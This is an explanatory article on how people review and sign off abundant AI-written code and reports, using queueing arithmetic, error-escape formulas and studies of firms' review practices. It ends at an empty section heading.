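# Human review of abundant AI output: checklists, spot checks and staged sign-off

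## What it means to review and sign off AI output

In a review, a person checks a finished piece of work for errors and decides whether to accept it before anyone uses it. Programmers review one another's code, referees review manuscripts for journals, and senior consultants read reports before clients do. A review usually ends in a sign-off, in which a named person records their approval and so takes responsibility for releasing the work. Someone can review work carefully without having the authority to release it, or sign off on work without having read it.

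Generative AI has made writing much faster than reading. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. One interviewee could now produce five proposed changes a day, but spent far more effort than before getting each one through review. Among respondents who had worked before AI wrote code, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. The developers were running into the limits of review capacity, which is the number of items the available reviewers can examine carefully in a given time.

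### From author to approver

Most of the research on review under AI concerns the pull request, a proposed change that an author submits for review before it is merged into the shared code that everyone else builds on. The code-hosting site GitHub describes the usual process in its guide *About pull requests*. The author makes a branch, an isolated copy of the code, saves changes there and opens the request. Reviewers see a description, the results of automated tests and scans, and a "diff", which shows the changed lines. They comment line by line and the author revises.

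A reviewer on GitHub can comment, approve or request changes. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* explains that the site can automatically ask the listed owners of a piece of code to review changes to it, and that administrators can block merging until the required approvals are in. Where approvals are required, clicking "approve" therefore both records the reviewer's judgement and helps clear the change for merging.

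Code review at Google has an extra first step. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how an author looks over the change alone, together with the findings of automatic analysers, before sending it to a reviewer. The reviewer comments, the author answers every open comment, and the reviewer marks the change "LGTM", for "Looks Good To Me". In the roughly nine million changes studied, from 2014 to 2016, the median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer. Most changes drew no comment beyond the approval. An approval without comments is hard to interpret because the reviewer may have read the change and had nothing to add, or may not have read it.

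Consultants draft a report, someone senior in the firm checks and releases it, and the client decides whether to accept it, pay for it and act on it. In The AQuA Book, the British government's guidance for its own analysts, *Definitions and concepts* names these roles: roughly, the commissioner asks for the work, the analyst does it, the assurer checks it and the approver releases it. The chapter *Delivery, communication and sign-off* asks the approver for evidence, such as the notes of a board meeting, that the work was properly reviewed and formally approved.

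In July 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm completed a report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the Targeted Compliance Framework, part of the country's welfare system. CFO Dive put the contract at about A$440,000. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a welfare academic's list of errors in the report. The department later released the list in *Documents released under FOI*. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. It also cited a real article under the wrong title, for a point that the welfare academic thought the article did not support. Fortune (2025) reported that the Deloitte report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

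Deloitte acknowledged that staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that the tools had likely contributed to the errors. At the department's request, it refunded the last instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer directed a fresh review, and the firm corrected the footnotes and the case summary but stood by its findings. Its chief executive then apologised, accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). On 3 February 2026 the department replaced the corrected report with another corrected version, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*. Both the firm and its client had missed the original errors, which were spotted by an outside reader who knew the literature.

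### What review is for

Most people would answer "to catch mistakes", and most programmers do. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), surveyed 873 programmers and testers and 165 managers at Microsoft. In both groups 44% put finding defects first among their reasons for review. The researchers then sorted 570 comments from real reviews. Only 14% concerned a defect, usually a small slip of logic, while 29% proposed improvements, such as clearer names or the removal of unused code, that had no bearing on correctness. (The 14% is a share of comments. Nobody counted the defects that the reviewers missed.)

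Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to how well reviewers understand the code. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding of a change, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take them longer to review. Reviewers who don't fully understand the code can still comment on its formatting.

Besides looking for errors, a reviewer has to judge whether the work should exist, because code can pass every test and still solve a problem that nobody had. AI tools have made this judgement a larger part of review. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of respondents said that their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, while 14% disagreed, and 56% said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. The shift is partly progress, because software removes small faults first, and partly extra work that authors have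 passed on to reviewers. One interviewee regularly asks authors whether they meant to include some piece of AI-written code, and often they did not.

Review also keeps people familiar with what they own. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced it mainly to force developers to write code that others could understand, and also so that more than one person would know each piece. Finding bugs was welcome but secondary. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also lists knowledge transfer, training newcomers and team awareness among the purposes of review. It is less clear how well these benefits hold up when AI writes the code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% said that review felt less like mentoring than before, but respondents split 43% to 38% on whether it had become less valuable for maintaining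 their understanding of the code, a gap too small to be conclusive.

The last purpose is to settle who answers for the work. Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, point out that a tool can do part of the evaluating but cannot bear responsibility, so the people around it stay formally accountable even as it becomes less clear who judged what. Authors used to carry a good share of this responsibility. Developers told Newman and colleagues, by 49% to 26%, that they now more often meet authors who cannot explain their own changes, and one interviewee complained of "zero responsibility on the authors". A written policy does not fix this. When KPMG withdrew a report with unsound citations in 2026, it said it expected staff to apply human oversight and verify sources, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations,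 fake citations*. PwC gave a similar assurance about its quality controls when the Financial Times asked about false footnotes in its Middle East reports, according to an article carried by The Irish Times (2026), *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations*.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that human review of AI-written code is not worth saving, because reviewers end up approving code that looks right and passes its tests when real scrutiny would take more effort than they can give. In his view, the review queue then delays work without improving quality. He proposes that an independent AI agent review the code, with a person called in only when an agent is unsure or a change crosses a set risk threshold.

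If he is right about how little human reviewers catch, that is a serious argument against relying on review to find errors. It is a weaker argument against review's other purposes. Someone still has to choose the risk threshold and answer for what passes below it, and a team that reads nothing will gradually lose its understanding of its own system. Having software do the first reading also risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI.

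### Counting the errors that escape

Finding errors is the one purpose of review that is easy to quantify. Let the volume, V, be the number of items that authors submit in a week, and let p be the share of items that contain a serious error. Coverage, c, is the share of all items that a person reviews. The detection rate, d, is the chance that a reviewer finds an error when the item under review contains one. An escaped error is an error that remains in work someone has let through.

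Of the V items, V × p are faulty. A faulty item reaches a reviewer with probability c, and the reviewer then finds the error with probability d. Review therefore removes a share c × d of the errors, and on average the rest get out:

escaped errors = V × p × (1 − c × d)

The share of errors a review stops is the share of the output that reviewers read multiplied by the share of errors they catch in what they read. Reading everything at a detection rate of 30% stops as many errors as reading half of it at 60%.

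The identity assumes that each faulty item contains one error and that reviewers pick items at random. Whether the first assumption holds depends on what counts as an item. GPTZero, a company known for software that detects AI-written text, examined the KPMG report and found that only 5 of its 45 citations correctly pointed to their source. The report can be counted as one faulty item with dozens of errors, or as 45 citations, 40 of them faulty. The second assumption fails whenever reviewers can tell which items are risky and check those first, because they then catch more errors than the identity predicts. The identity also assumes that authors fix whatever reviewers find.

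The running example is an invented team, and all its numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the sums easy. The team used to produce 160 changes a week, and with AI tools it now produces 480. Five per cent of changes contain a serious error, the same as before the tools. A careful review takes 30 minutes and finds a serious error, when there is one, 60% of the time. The reviewers have 100 hours a week in total, enough for 200 reviews.

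| Per week | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted (V) | 160 | 480 |
| Changes with a serious error (V × p) | 8 | 24 |
| Changes reviewed | 160 | 200 |
| Coverage (c) | 100% | 41.7% |
| Errors caught | 4.8 | 6 |
| Errors escaped | 3.2 | 18 |

The 100 hours are not outlandish. Sadowski and colleagues estimated from Google's logs that developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on review in 2016, at which rate about 31 developers would supply them. The median respondent in the 2026 survey reported 6 to 10 hours, which would take 10 to 17 people. (One figure comes from logs and the other from memory, at different companies, so the pair is no proof of a trend.)

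Volume has tripled, but escaped errors have risen more than fivefold, from 3.2 to 18, because the team can review only 200 changes a week. Those reviews catch 200 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 6 errors, however many changes are submitted. Each change up to the 200th adds 0.02 escaped errors on average, while each one after that goes unreviewed and adds 0.05.

The team could instead spread its 100 hours over all 480 changes, at 12.5 minutes each. Coverage would return to 100%, and the team would catch more errors than it does now as long as the hurried reviewers still found more than 25% of them. Experiments would be needed to find out whether they would, because the formula can't be used to predict it.

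Submitting less work would lower V directly, but it would also give up much of what the team wanted from AI. The usual remedies leave V alone and work on the other terms:

- A checklist acts mainly on d when it is an inspection checklist, a list of faults or questions that directs a reviewer's search through a finished item, and it can lower p when it is a procedure checklist, with which authors confirm that they have carried out the steps of a task.
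- A spot check is careful review of a sample, used to judge or police the rest; it accepts a low c and yields an estimate of p for the items that nobody read.
- Pre-review, meaning checks by the author or by software before another person gets the request, lowers p, and sorting by risk then puts items into risk tiers, classes that get the same depth of review because errors in them are about equally likely and costly, so that a limited c falls where the faulty or costly items are.
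- Staged sign-off sends an item past a second checker or a named approver before release, which raises the combined d for that item and, because every additional reading comes out of the same 100 hours, can reduce c for the others.

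## Why review becomes the slowest step

Herbert Simon argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). People then have to choose what to attend to. The team in the running example faces this problem because AI has made changes quick to write, while reading one carefully still takes half an hour.

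*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes reviewers' time and expertise as a finite shared resource. An author who submits AI-written code without checking it finishes sooner and leaves the checking to a reviewer. Each author therefore has a reason to submit more than the reviewers can read, even when the team would do better if everyone submitted less.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most that anyone can gain by speeding up one step of a longer process. Suppose that delivering a change takes one unit of time, of which writing takes a share f and everything else, including review, takes 1 − f. If a tool makes writing s times faster and the other steps take as long as before, then:

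speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If writing is 30% of delivery time and becomes ten times faster, delivery takes 0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the old time, a speedup of 1.37. Even if writing took no time at, all the speedup would be only 1/0.70 = 1.43. The 30% is realistic for software, where the consultancy Bain put writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of the development lifecycle, according to Dubach in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved*.

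The law assumes that faster writing leaves the other steps alone. If they slow down, the gain shrinks, and it vanishes once they take 0.97 of the old total instead of 0.70, an increase of 39%. Some slowing does seem to happen: Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that the average time from submitting a change to merging it rose 49% after firms adopted AI agents, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). (Waiting to merge is only one part of the other 70%, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.)

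### How a review queue grows

Amdahl's law applies to a single change. When many changes arrive, they also wait for one another, and the team's weekly output depends on its slowest step. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies Goldratt's Theory of Constraints, a management theory, to code review. Under this theory, writing code faster does not raise output while the capacity for review and approval stays the same.

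Little's law connects the length of a queue to the wait. Let λ be the average number of changes that arrive in a week, W the average time that a change spends waiting and under review, and L the average number of changes in that state at any moment. Then:

L = λ × W

If 160 changes arrive each week and each stays open for a quarter of a week, about 40 are open on average. This relationship, Little's law, holds whatever the pattern of arrivals, as long as the team closes changes as fast as they arrive in the long run. A team that completes 200 reviews a week can therefore keep the average stay to a quarter of a week by capping open changes at 50.

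To find W itself requires a model. The simplest one treats the whole team as a single pooled reviewer who handles one change at a time and completes μ = 200 a week on average. Changes arrive at random, and reviews vary in length so irregularly that the time already spent on one gives no clue to the time remaining. A new change then finds L others ahead of it on average. All of them, and the new change itself, take 1/μ of a week each, so W = (L + 1)/μ. Substituting λ × W for L and rearranging gives:

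W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The delay depends on the spare capacity. In a 40-hour week, it works out as follows:

| Changes submitted per week | Capacity used | Average time to a decision | Changes open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80% | 1 working hour | 4 |
| 190 | 95% | 4 working hours | 19 |
| 198 | 99% | 20 working hours | 99 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the volume rises by 24% and the delay rises twentyfold, although the reviewers have enough hours in every row. This happens because changes arrive in bunches, and a reviewer with nothing to do on Tuesday can't use the time to read what arrives on Thursday. The wait stays down to an hour when reviewers are idle for a fifth of their review hours, so a manager who fills that time with more work makes the wait longer.

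These figures are optimistic because they assume that reviewers share one queue. Suppose instead that ten reviewers each have 10 hours a week and a separate queue. Each can review 20 changes a week and receives 16, so the average time to a decision is 1/(20 − 16) of a week, or 10 working hours instead of one. Code from AI agents often goes through just one person. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou found that 78.9% of 25,264 agent-written pull requests on GitHub were each handled by a single developer, as Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports.

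At 480 changes a week, the formula no longer applies because the queue has no steady state. The backlog grows by 280 changes every week. After four weeks it stands at 1,120, and the reviewers would need another 5.6 weeks to clear it even if no new changes arrived. No team lets the backlog grow like this for long.

### Hold, skip or skim

The team can hold work back until someone has reviewed it, let some of it through unread, or skim everything. All three policies use the same 100 hours:

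| Policy | Changes shipped | Errors escaped | Errors per 100 shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold: review 200 carefully, ship only those | 200 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Skip: review 200 carefully, ship all 480 | 480 | 18 | 3.75 |
| Skim all 480, finding 25% of errors | 480 | 18 | 3.75 |
| Skim all 480, finding 40% of errors | 480 | 14.4 | 3.0 |

Holding work back keeps quality at its pre-AI level of two escaped errors per 100 changes. But the team writes three times as much as before and ships only 25% more, because requiring a person to read every line caps the output of AI agents at review capacity (*Beyond Code Generation*, 2026). Each week 280 finished changes go stale, and authors who notice this have little reason to keep writing as much.

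Skipping review ships those 280 changes and lets through 14 more errors, one for every 20 changes. This is better than holding the changes if the harm from one serious error is smaller than the benefit of 20 average changes. That may well be true for an internal dashboard, but almost certainly not for a payment system.

Skimming beats skipping only if reviewers detect more than 25% of errors, the threshold worked out earlier. They would detect exactly 25% if they found errors in proportion to their time (12.5/30 of 60%). Skimming is therefore better if the early minutes of a review are the most productive, as they might be when the faults are obvious, but worse if reviewers spend those minutes working out what the change does before they can find errors. The latter is plausible given how much understanding the programmers Bacchelli and Bird studied said that finding defects requires. To match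 the error rate of holding, skimmers would need to find 60% of errors in 12.5 minutes, the same share that they now find in 30.

The team could also add review hours. Reviewing all 480 changes carefully would take 240 hours, so the team would need another 140 hours a week, partly from the time its authors save. Even then, reviewers would have no spare time, and the queue table suggests that the wait would be long.

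### From code written to software released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records of their work with Microsoft's confidential data on who used its Copilot tools. The figures here come from the version of 27 May 2026, a working paper that has not been through peer review. (Infobae gives the number of developers as more than 500,000, which may come from a later version.)

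The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Synchronous agents write and edit files while the developer watches, and asynchronous agents take a task away and return with a pull request. The researchers matched people who adopted a tool with developers who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because people who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. For asynchronous agents they counted the agents' own contributions as a share of the developer's earlier output. The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

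| Stage | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated |

The paper's headline figures combine these effects. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when synchronous agents are added, and 180% when asynchronous agents are added too, but projects rise by only 50% and releases by 30%. The effects generally shrink down the table, but asynchronous agents increase pull requests more than commits, probably because they open pull requests themselves.

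Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Its central quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The elasticity would be infinite if more code could fully replace the effort of reviewing and integrating it, and zero if each piece of code needed a fixed amount of that effort. They estimate it at 0.25, close to fixed proportions, so more code adds little without more effort to review and integrate it.

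If the output of one stage rises by a factor A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the fitted model gives the next stage's output as:

growth factor = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the fitted weight on the previous stage's output, and the exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, from which the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files. The measured figure was 1.51. However large A becomes, the multiple for files cannot exceed 1.59. If the formula is applied through all five later stages, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

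Synchronous agents already exceed that ceiling, with 20% more releases. The model was fitted to autocomplete alone, which helps only with writing lines of code, whereas agents also help with later stages, so the elasticity estimated from it is a poor guide to the limits of later tools. The elasticity also covers all the human work between stages, including design, coordination and deciding what to release, so it can't be used to work out how much of the loss is due to review.

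Another weakness is that the model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, although people can move to where the work is. In the model in *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, researchers can shift their time. Their overall gain hardly depends on the elasticity, because the time they move away from coding offsets the loss. Demirer's own advice, reported in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, is to move resources to the end of the process.

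Some checks support the measured gains in commits. Busy periods could explain part of the gains, since people tend to adopt a tool when they have a lot to do. But the researchers found no lasting rise in commits among developers who took up GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features. Commits rose 23% among developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software that may itself raise productivity, compared with 109% for synchronous agents. The figures for releases are less certain. They cover only developers who had released something shortly before adoption, and they vary by tool: 29% for Claude Code, but about 1% for GitHub's synchronous agent and 0% for OpenAI's Codex, neither distinguishable from no effect. The data also leave out most commercial software, which companies keep in private repositories.

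Gains in output can also be lost after release, as app stores show. New iOS apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in the iOS, Android or Chrome stores. The researchers cannot tell whether many of the additional apps were poor or users had no more attention to give them.

### When checking costs less than producing

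Review can be faster than writing when someone has stated exactly what counts as correct and a machine can apply that statement. A programmer can write a test once, and a computer can then run it in seconds on every later version of the code. Similarly, a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof without a mathematician reading it. People still have to confirm that the test covers the right cases or that the theorem says what they meant, but they may have much less to read, since a ten-line test can exercise thousands of lines of code.

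A consultant's report comes with no such statement. A reviewer has to find each source, read it and compare it with the claim. In the Deloitte report, a catalogue search would have exposed the two books that do not exist, but a reviewer had to know or read a real article to discover that it did not support the point. At an assumed ten minutes per source, the 45 citations in KPMG's report would take seven and a half hours to check. The reviewer would still have to assess the argument and look for omitted evidence. AI can write another such report in minutes, and polished prose no longer shows that the author took care over it.

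Code usually falls somewhere between these cases, because tests cover only part of what matters. One interviewee in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) reported that manual review of an AI-written implementation takes "three to four times as long" as generating it. For a developer who does both in turn, review then fills 75–80% of the time, so by Amdahl's law even instant generation would raise output by only 25–33%. (This is one person's estimate, not a measurement.)

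The effort required to check work also affects whether people do it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. An author who puts the supporting passage next to each citation therefore saves the reviewer time and makes the reviewer more likely to check it.

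### What better models would change

Output from better models may need less review. Chen and Stratton think that much of the bottleneck could shrink if AI-written code improves enough, though Infobae reports that their data do not yet show this. Demirer and colleagues also expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over later stages. By contrast, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* divides knowledge work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argues that AI shortens only the execution and that greater capability alone will not automate the rest. Even if this is right, people could decide what to build and answer for the result while leaving most of the code unread, if errors were rare enough and did little enough harm.

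How rare depends on what an error costs. A review finds a serious error with probability p × d, the share of faulty changes times the detection rate. If an escaped error costs k hours of work and a review takes r hours, then review pays for itself when:

p × d × k > r

In the running example this is 0.05 × 0.6 × k > 0.5, so review is worth the half hour it takes whenever an error would take more than about 17 hours to deal with. If models became ten times more reliable, the threshold would rise to 167 hours, and the team could reasonably stop reviewing much of its minor work. For an error that would take 1,000 hours to deal with, such as a leak of customer data, review would still be worthwhile as long as more than one change in 1,200 contained such an error.

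Higher volume lowers the acceptable error rate further. Before AI, the team shipped 3.2 serious errors a week. To ship all 480 changes unread and do no worse, it would need an error rate of one change in 150 (0.67%) instead of one in 20. If the volume tripled again, the rate would have to fall to one in 450.

The harm from each error would also have to stay the same, and it could well rise. A team that no longer reads its code will take longer to trace and fix a fault, and one model used throughout a company can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of changes. Rarer errors may also be subtler, which would lower d and weaken the case for human review without making the work safer. The team would also have to know that p had fallen. Passing tests cannot show this for errors the tests do not cover, so someone would still have to examine finished work and count the errors.

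## What has happened to review in firms, laboratories and public projects

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed the engineering staff a target, which was to use AI to double each engineer's monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed, using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers agreed not to name the company, which sells a customer support platform to businesses. Because it paid for AI coding tools without limits on seats or use, they treat its results as an upper bound, not an industry average.

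The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

### How much of the growth came from AI

Comparing people who used AI with people who didn't would be misleading, because the early adopters already submitted far more pull requests than their colleagues. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output with the same developer's earlier output, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If a developer's output rises by 30% after she starts using AI, while theirs rises by 10%, the method credits AI with 1.30/1.10, or about 18%. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and a staggered one when people start at different times, as they did here. The simplest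 version is a regression:

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β₁ × Adoptedᵢₜ + β₂ × Postₜ + εᵢₜ

yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests developer i opened in month t, and αᵢ is that developer's usual level. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used AI, Post is 1 for everyone after the email, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a coefficient b multiplies output by eᵇ. He and colleagues estimated β₁ at 0.354, a 42% rise, and β₂ at 0.093, a rise of about 10%.

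The size of the AI effect depends on the method. It falls to 22% in a stricter model with a separate term for every calendar month, and to 14% or 18% under two newer methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted. Neither of the last two results is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think the newer methods understate an effect that grows with use. In their data, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and had doubled after nine months. All of these estimates assume that, without AI, adopters' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues'. The flat trend before adoption supports this, but keen developers may still have changed other habits in the month they took up AI.

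People do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a target based on a count also tempts them to do so. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Reviewers received more changes and larger ones, which was worse for them than splitting would have been.

### Where the extra reading went

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025 to April 2026, while the number of developers reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that human reviewers approved without comment stayed at about half.

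Because the total tripled, falling shares can hide rising amounts. The table applies the percentages to every 100 pull requests that the company used to produce, on the assumption that the shares and the volume start from the same period:

| For every 100 pull requests before | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| of which with a human comment | 39 | 65 |
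| of which without one | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before. Reviews with a comment rose by two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer wrote about as many as before. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have done a fairly fixed amount of careful review, and the additional changes got a quick approval or no human reader.

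A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but one who approves twice as many changes has to spend less time on each or give up other work. The company both skipped and skimmed reviews, even as it added reviewers.

AI-labelled changes that still went to a human reviewer took longer to merge. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the June email, the AI-labelled ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. They did not go through more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers engaged more closely, not that authors did more rework. The AI-labelled tasks may also have been harder, in which case AI would not be the cause of the delay. Late in the period, the company began sending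 some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so it kept pace mainly by bypassing its human reviewers.

### Why flat merge and revert rates prove little

The company merged most of what its developers submitted, both before and after. He et al. call the merge rate essentially flat, although in their data it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share not merged rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality here because it measures how often work passes review, and the company had changed its review process.

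Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are more informative because they come after merging. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after merging an AI-labelled change, authors did not open bug fixes in the same part of the code more often than new features. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop. They do not claim that it held steady, since neither measure captures incidents, hard-to-maintain code or unnoticed defects.

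The invented team shows how insensitive the revert rate can be. When the team's volume tripled, its escaped errors rose from 2% of changes to 3.75%. If it reverted one escaped error in ten, reverts would rise only from 0.2% of changes to 0.375%, and a modest drop in reverts for other reasons would cancel out that increase.

In the study by He and colleagues, however, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, when adjusted to April 2026 levels of AI use. The company may have used its new capacity to fix old faults, or it may have been fixing new ones. The researchers could not tell which because they had no records from an issue tracker, the system in which a company logs faults and tasks.

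### Slower, fuller review in 655 firms

The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton found something different in their working paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. The 14 November 2026 version draws on 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The data run from January 2021 to August 2026 and come from Jellyfish, which sells analytics to engineering managers. Chen and Stratton compared firms before and after they adopted AI agents, using the fact that firms adopted them at different times.

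After adoption, pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for an approving reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. The total rose by less than either part, which is impossible for simple averages, so the three figures presumably come from separate estimates. Comments per change rose by 38.6%. Firms also moved people from coding to review, with labour spent on coding falling by an estimated 22.7% and labour spent on review rising by an estimated 43.4%.

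Finished work grew much less than code did. Resolved items in the firms' issue trackers rose by 13.7%, which the paper describes as borderline. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

Woodruff had expected teams to start rubber-stamping changes, but he withdrew that claim after reading the paper. He now sees the slowdown as a sign that review is working, with reviewers catching poor changes and returning them. This view has some support in an earlier version of the paper, in which the share of pull requests that human reviewers sent back for corrections almost doubled, according to Infobae. The average time to merge also rose in that version, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. But the longer wait is not evidence of rigour, because pull requests sit unread for part of that time, which makes them no safer.

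The results have changed as the tools and the sample have changed. When Jellyfish publicised a preliminary version covering 500 companies, it said its data showed pull requests moving through faster. The later results agree with data from another vendor, Faros AI, which studied more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams in 2025. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports Faros AI's finding that teams using AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their review time was 91% longer, the average pull request was 154% larger and bug counts were 9% higher.

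### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes down to how much additional work arrived and how many people were there to read it:

| | He and colleagues | Chen and Stratton |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | One company with a target to double output | 655 firms |
| Pull requests | +210% | +36% |
| Review effort | Reviewers +50% | Review labour +43% |
| Human comments | Share of changes with one: 39% to 21% | Comments per change: +39% |
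| Delay | AI-labelled changes 20% longer in review | Time to approval 56% longer |
| Signs of faults | Share of reverts slightly down | Bug reports per developer unchanged |

In the average firm, review labour grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests, so each change could get about 6% more review labour (1.434/1.357). In the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers per pull request fell by about half (1.5/3.1). A firm whose output grows by a third can keep up by moving people to review, if it accepts some delay. If its output triples, it would have to move most of its staff. The first case measures hours of labour and the second counts reviewers, but the gap between them is too large to be explained by the difference in units.

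The company also relied far more on software, with AI reviewing about 84% of its pull requests. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing. In the October version, AI agents took part in only 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23% of review comments. A tool that approves minor changes by itself leaves less for people to read than one that only adds comments.

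The measures also differ. The average number of comments can rise while fewer changes get any, if reviewers concentrate on the changes that worry them. This seems to have happened in He and colleagues' data. On the logarithmic scale they use, the average number of human comments on a developer's pull requests rose by at least 40% after the June email, about as much as in Chen and Stratton's sample, while the share of changes with a reviewer's comment fell. Some of the additional comments may be developers' replies to AI reviewers on their own changes. Approval times similarly leave out changes that are merged without approval.

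The two results can both be right. Under moderate pressure, reviewers work through a longer queue and comment more, but under heavy pressure the firm stops sending them everything. The average over 655 firms could include some like the company He and colleagues studied. Woodruff adds that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, which would make the average look better than the industry really is.

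### What faster review would be worth

Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the years to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off because, as in Amdahl's law, the slow step limits the whole process. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Firms would then produce 2.8 times as much as they would with review at its current pace, given the same progress in writing code.

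These projections come from a model that has not been peer reviewed, and the larger one depends on review becoming faster without becoming worse. Woodruff worries about how managers will interpret that larger projection. They could shorten the time to approval by asking for smaller changes, writing better tests and buying tools that help people understand a change, but they could also shorten it by raising the limit for automatic approval or setting a target for time to merge.

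When the invented team's reviewers skim, they detect only 25% of errors. They get through 2.4 times as many changes as when they read 200 carefully, but catch no more errors. A manager who tracked only speed would mistake this for a large improvement.

Hiring may not help quickly either, because a newcomer has to learn the system before adding much to review capacity. Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data, and he infers that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system. He gives 17.2% as the share expected if reviewers were chosen at random, but that figure may just be the remainder, since the two add up to exactly 100%.

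### What reviewers report

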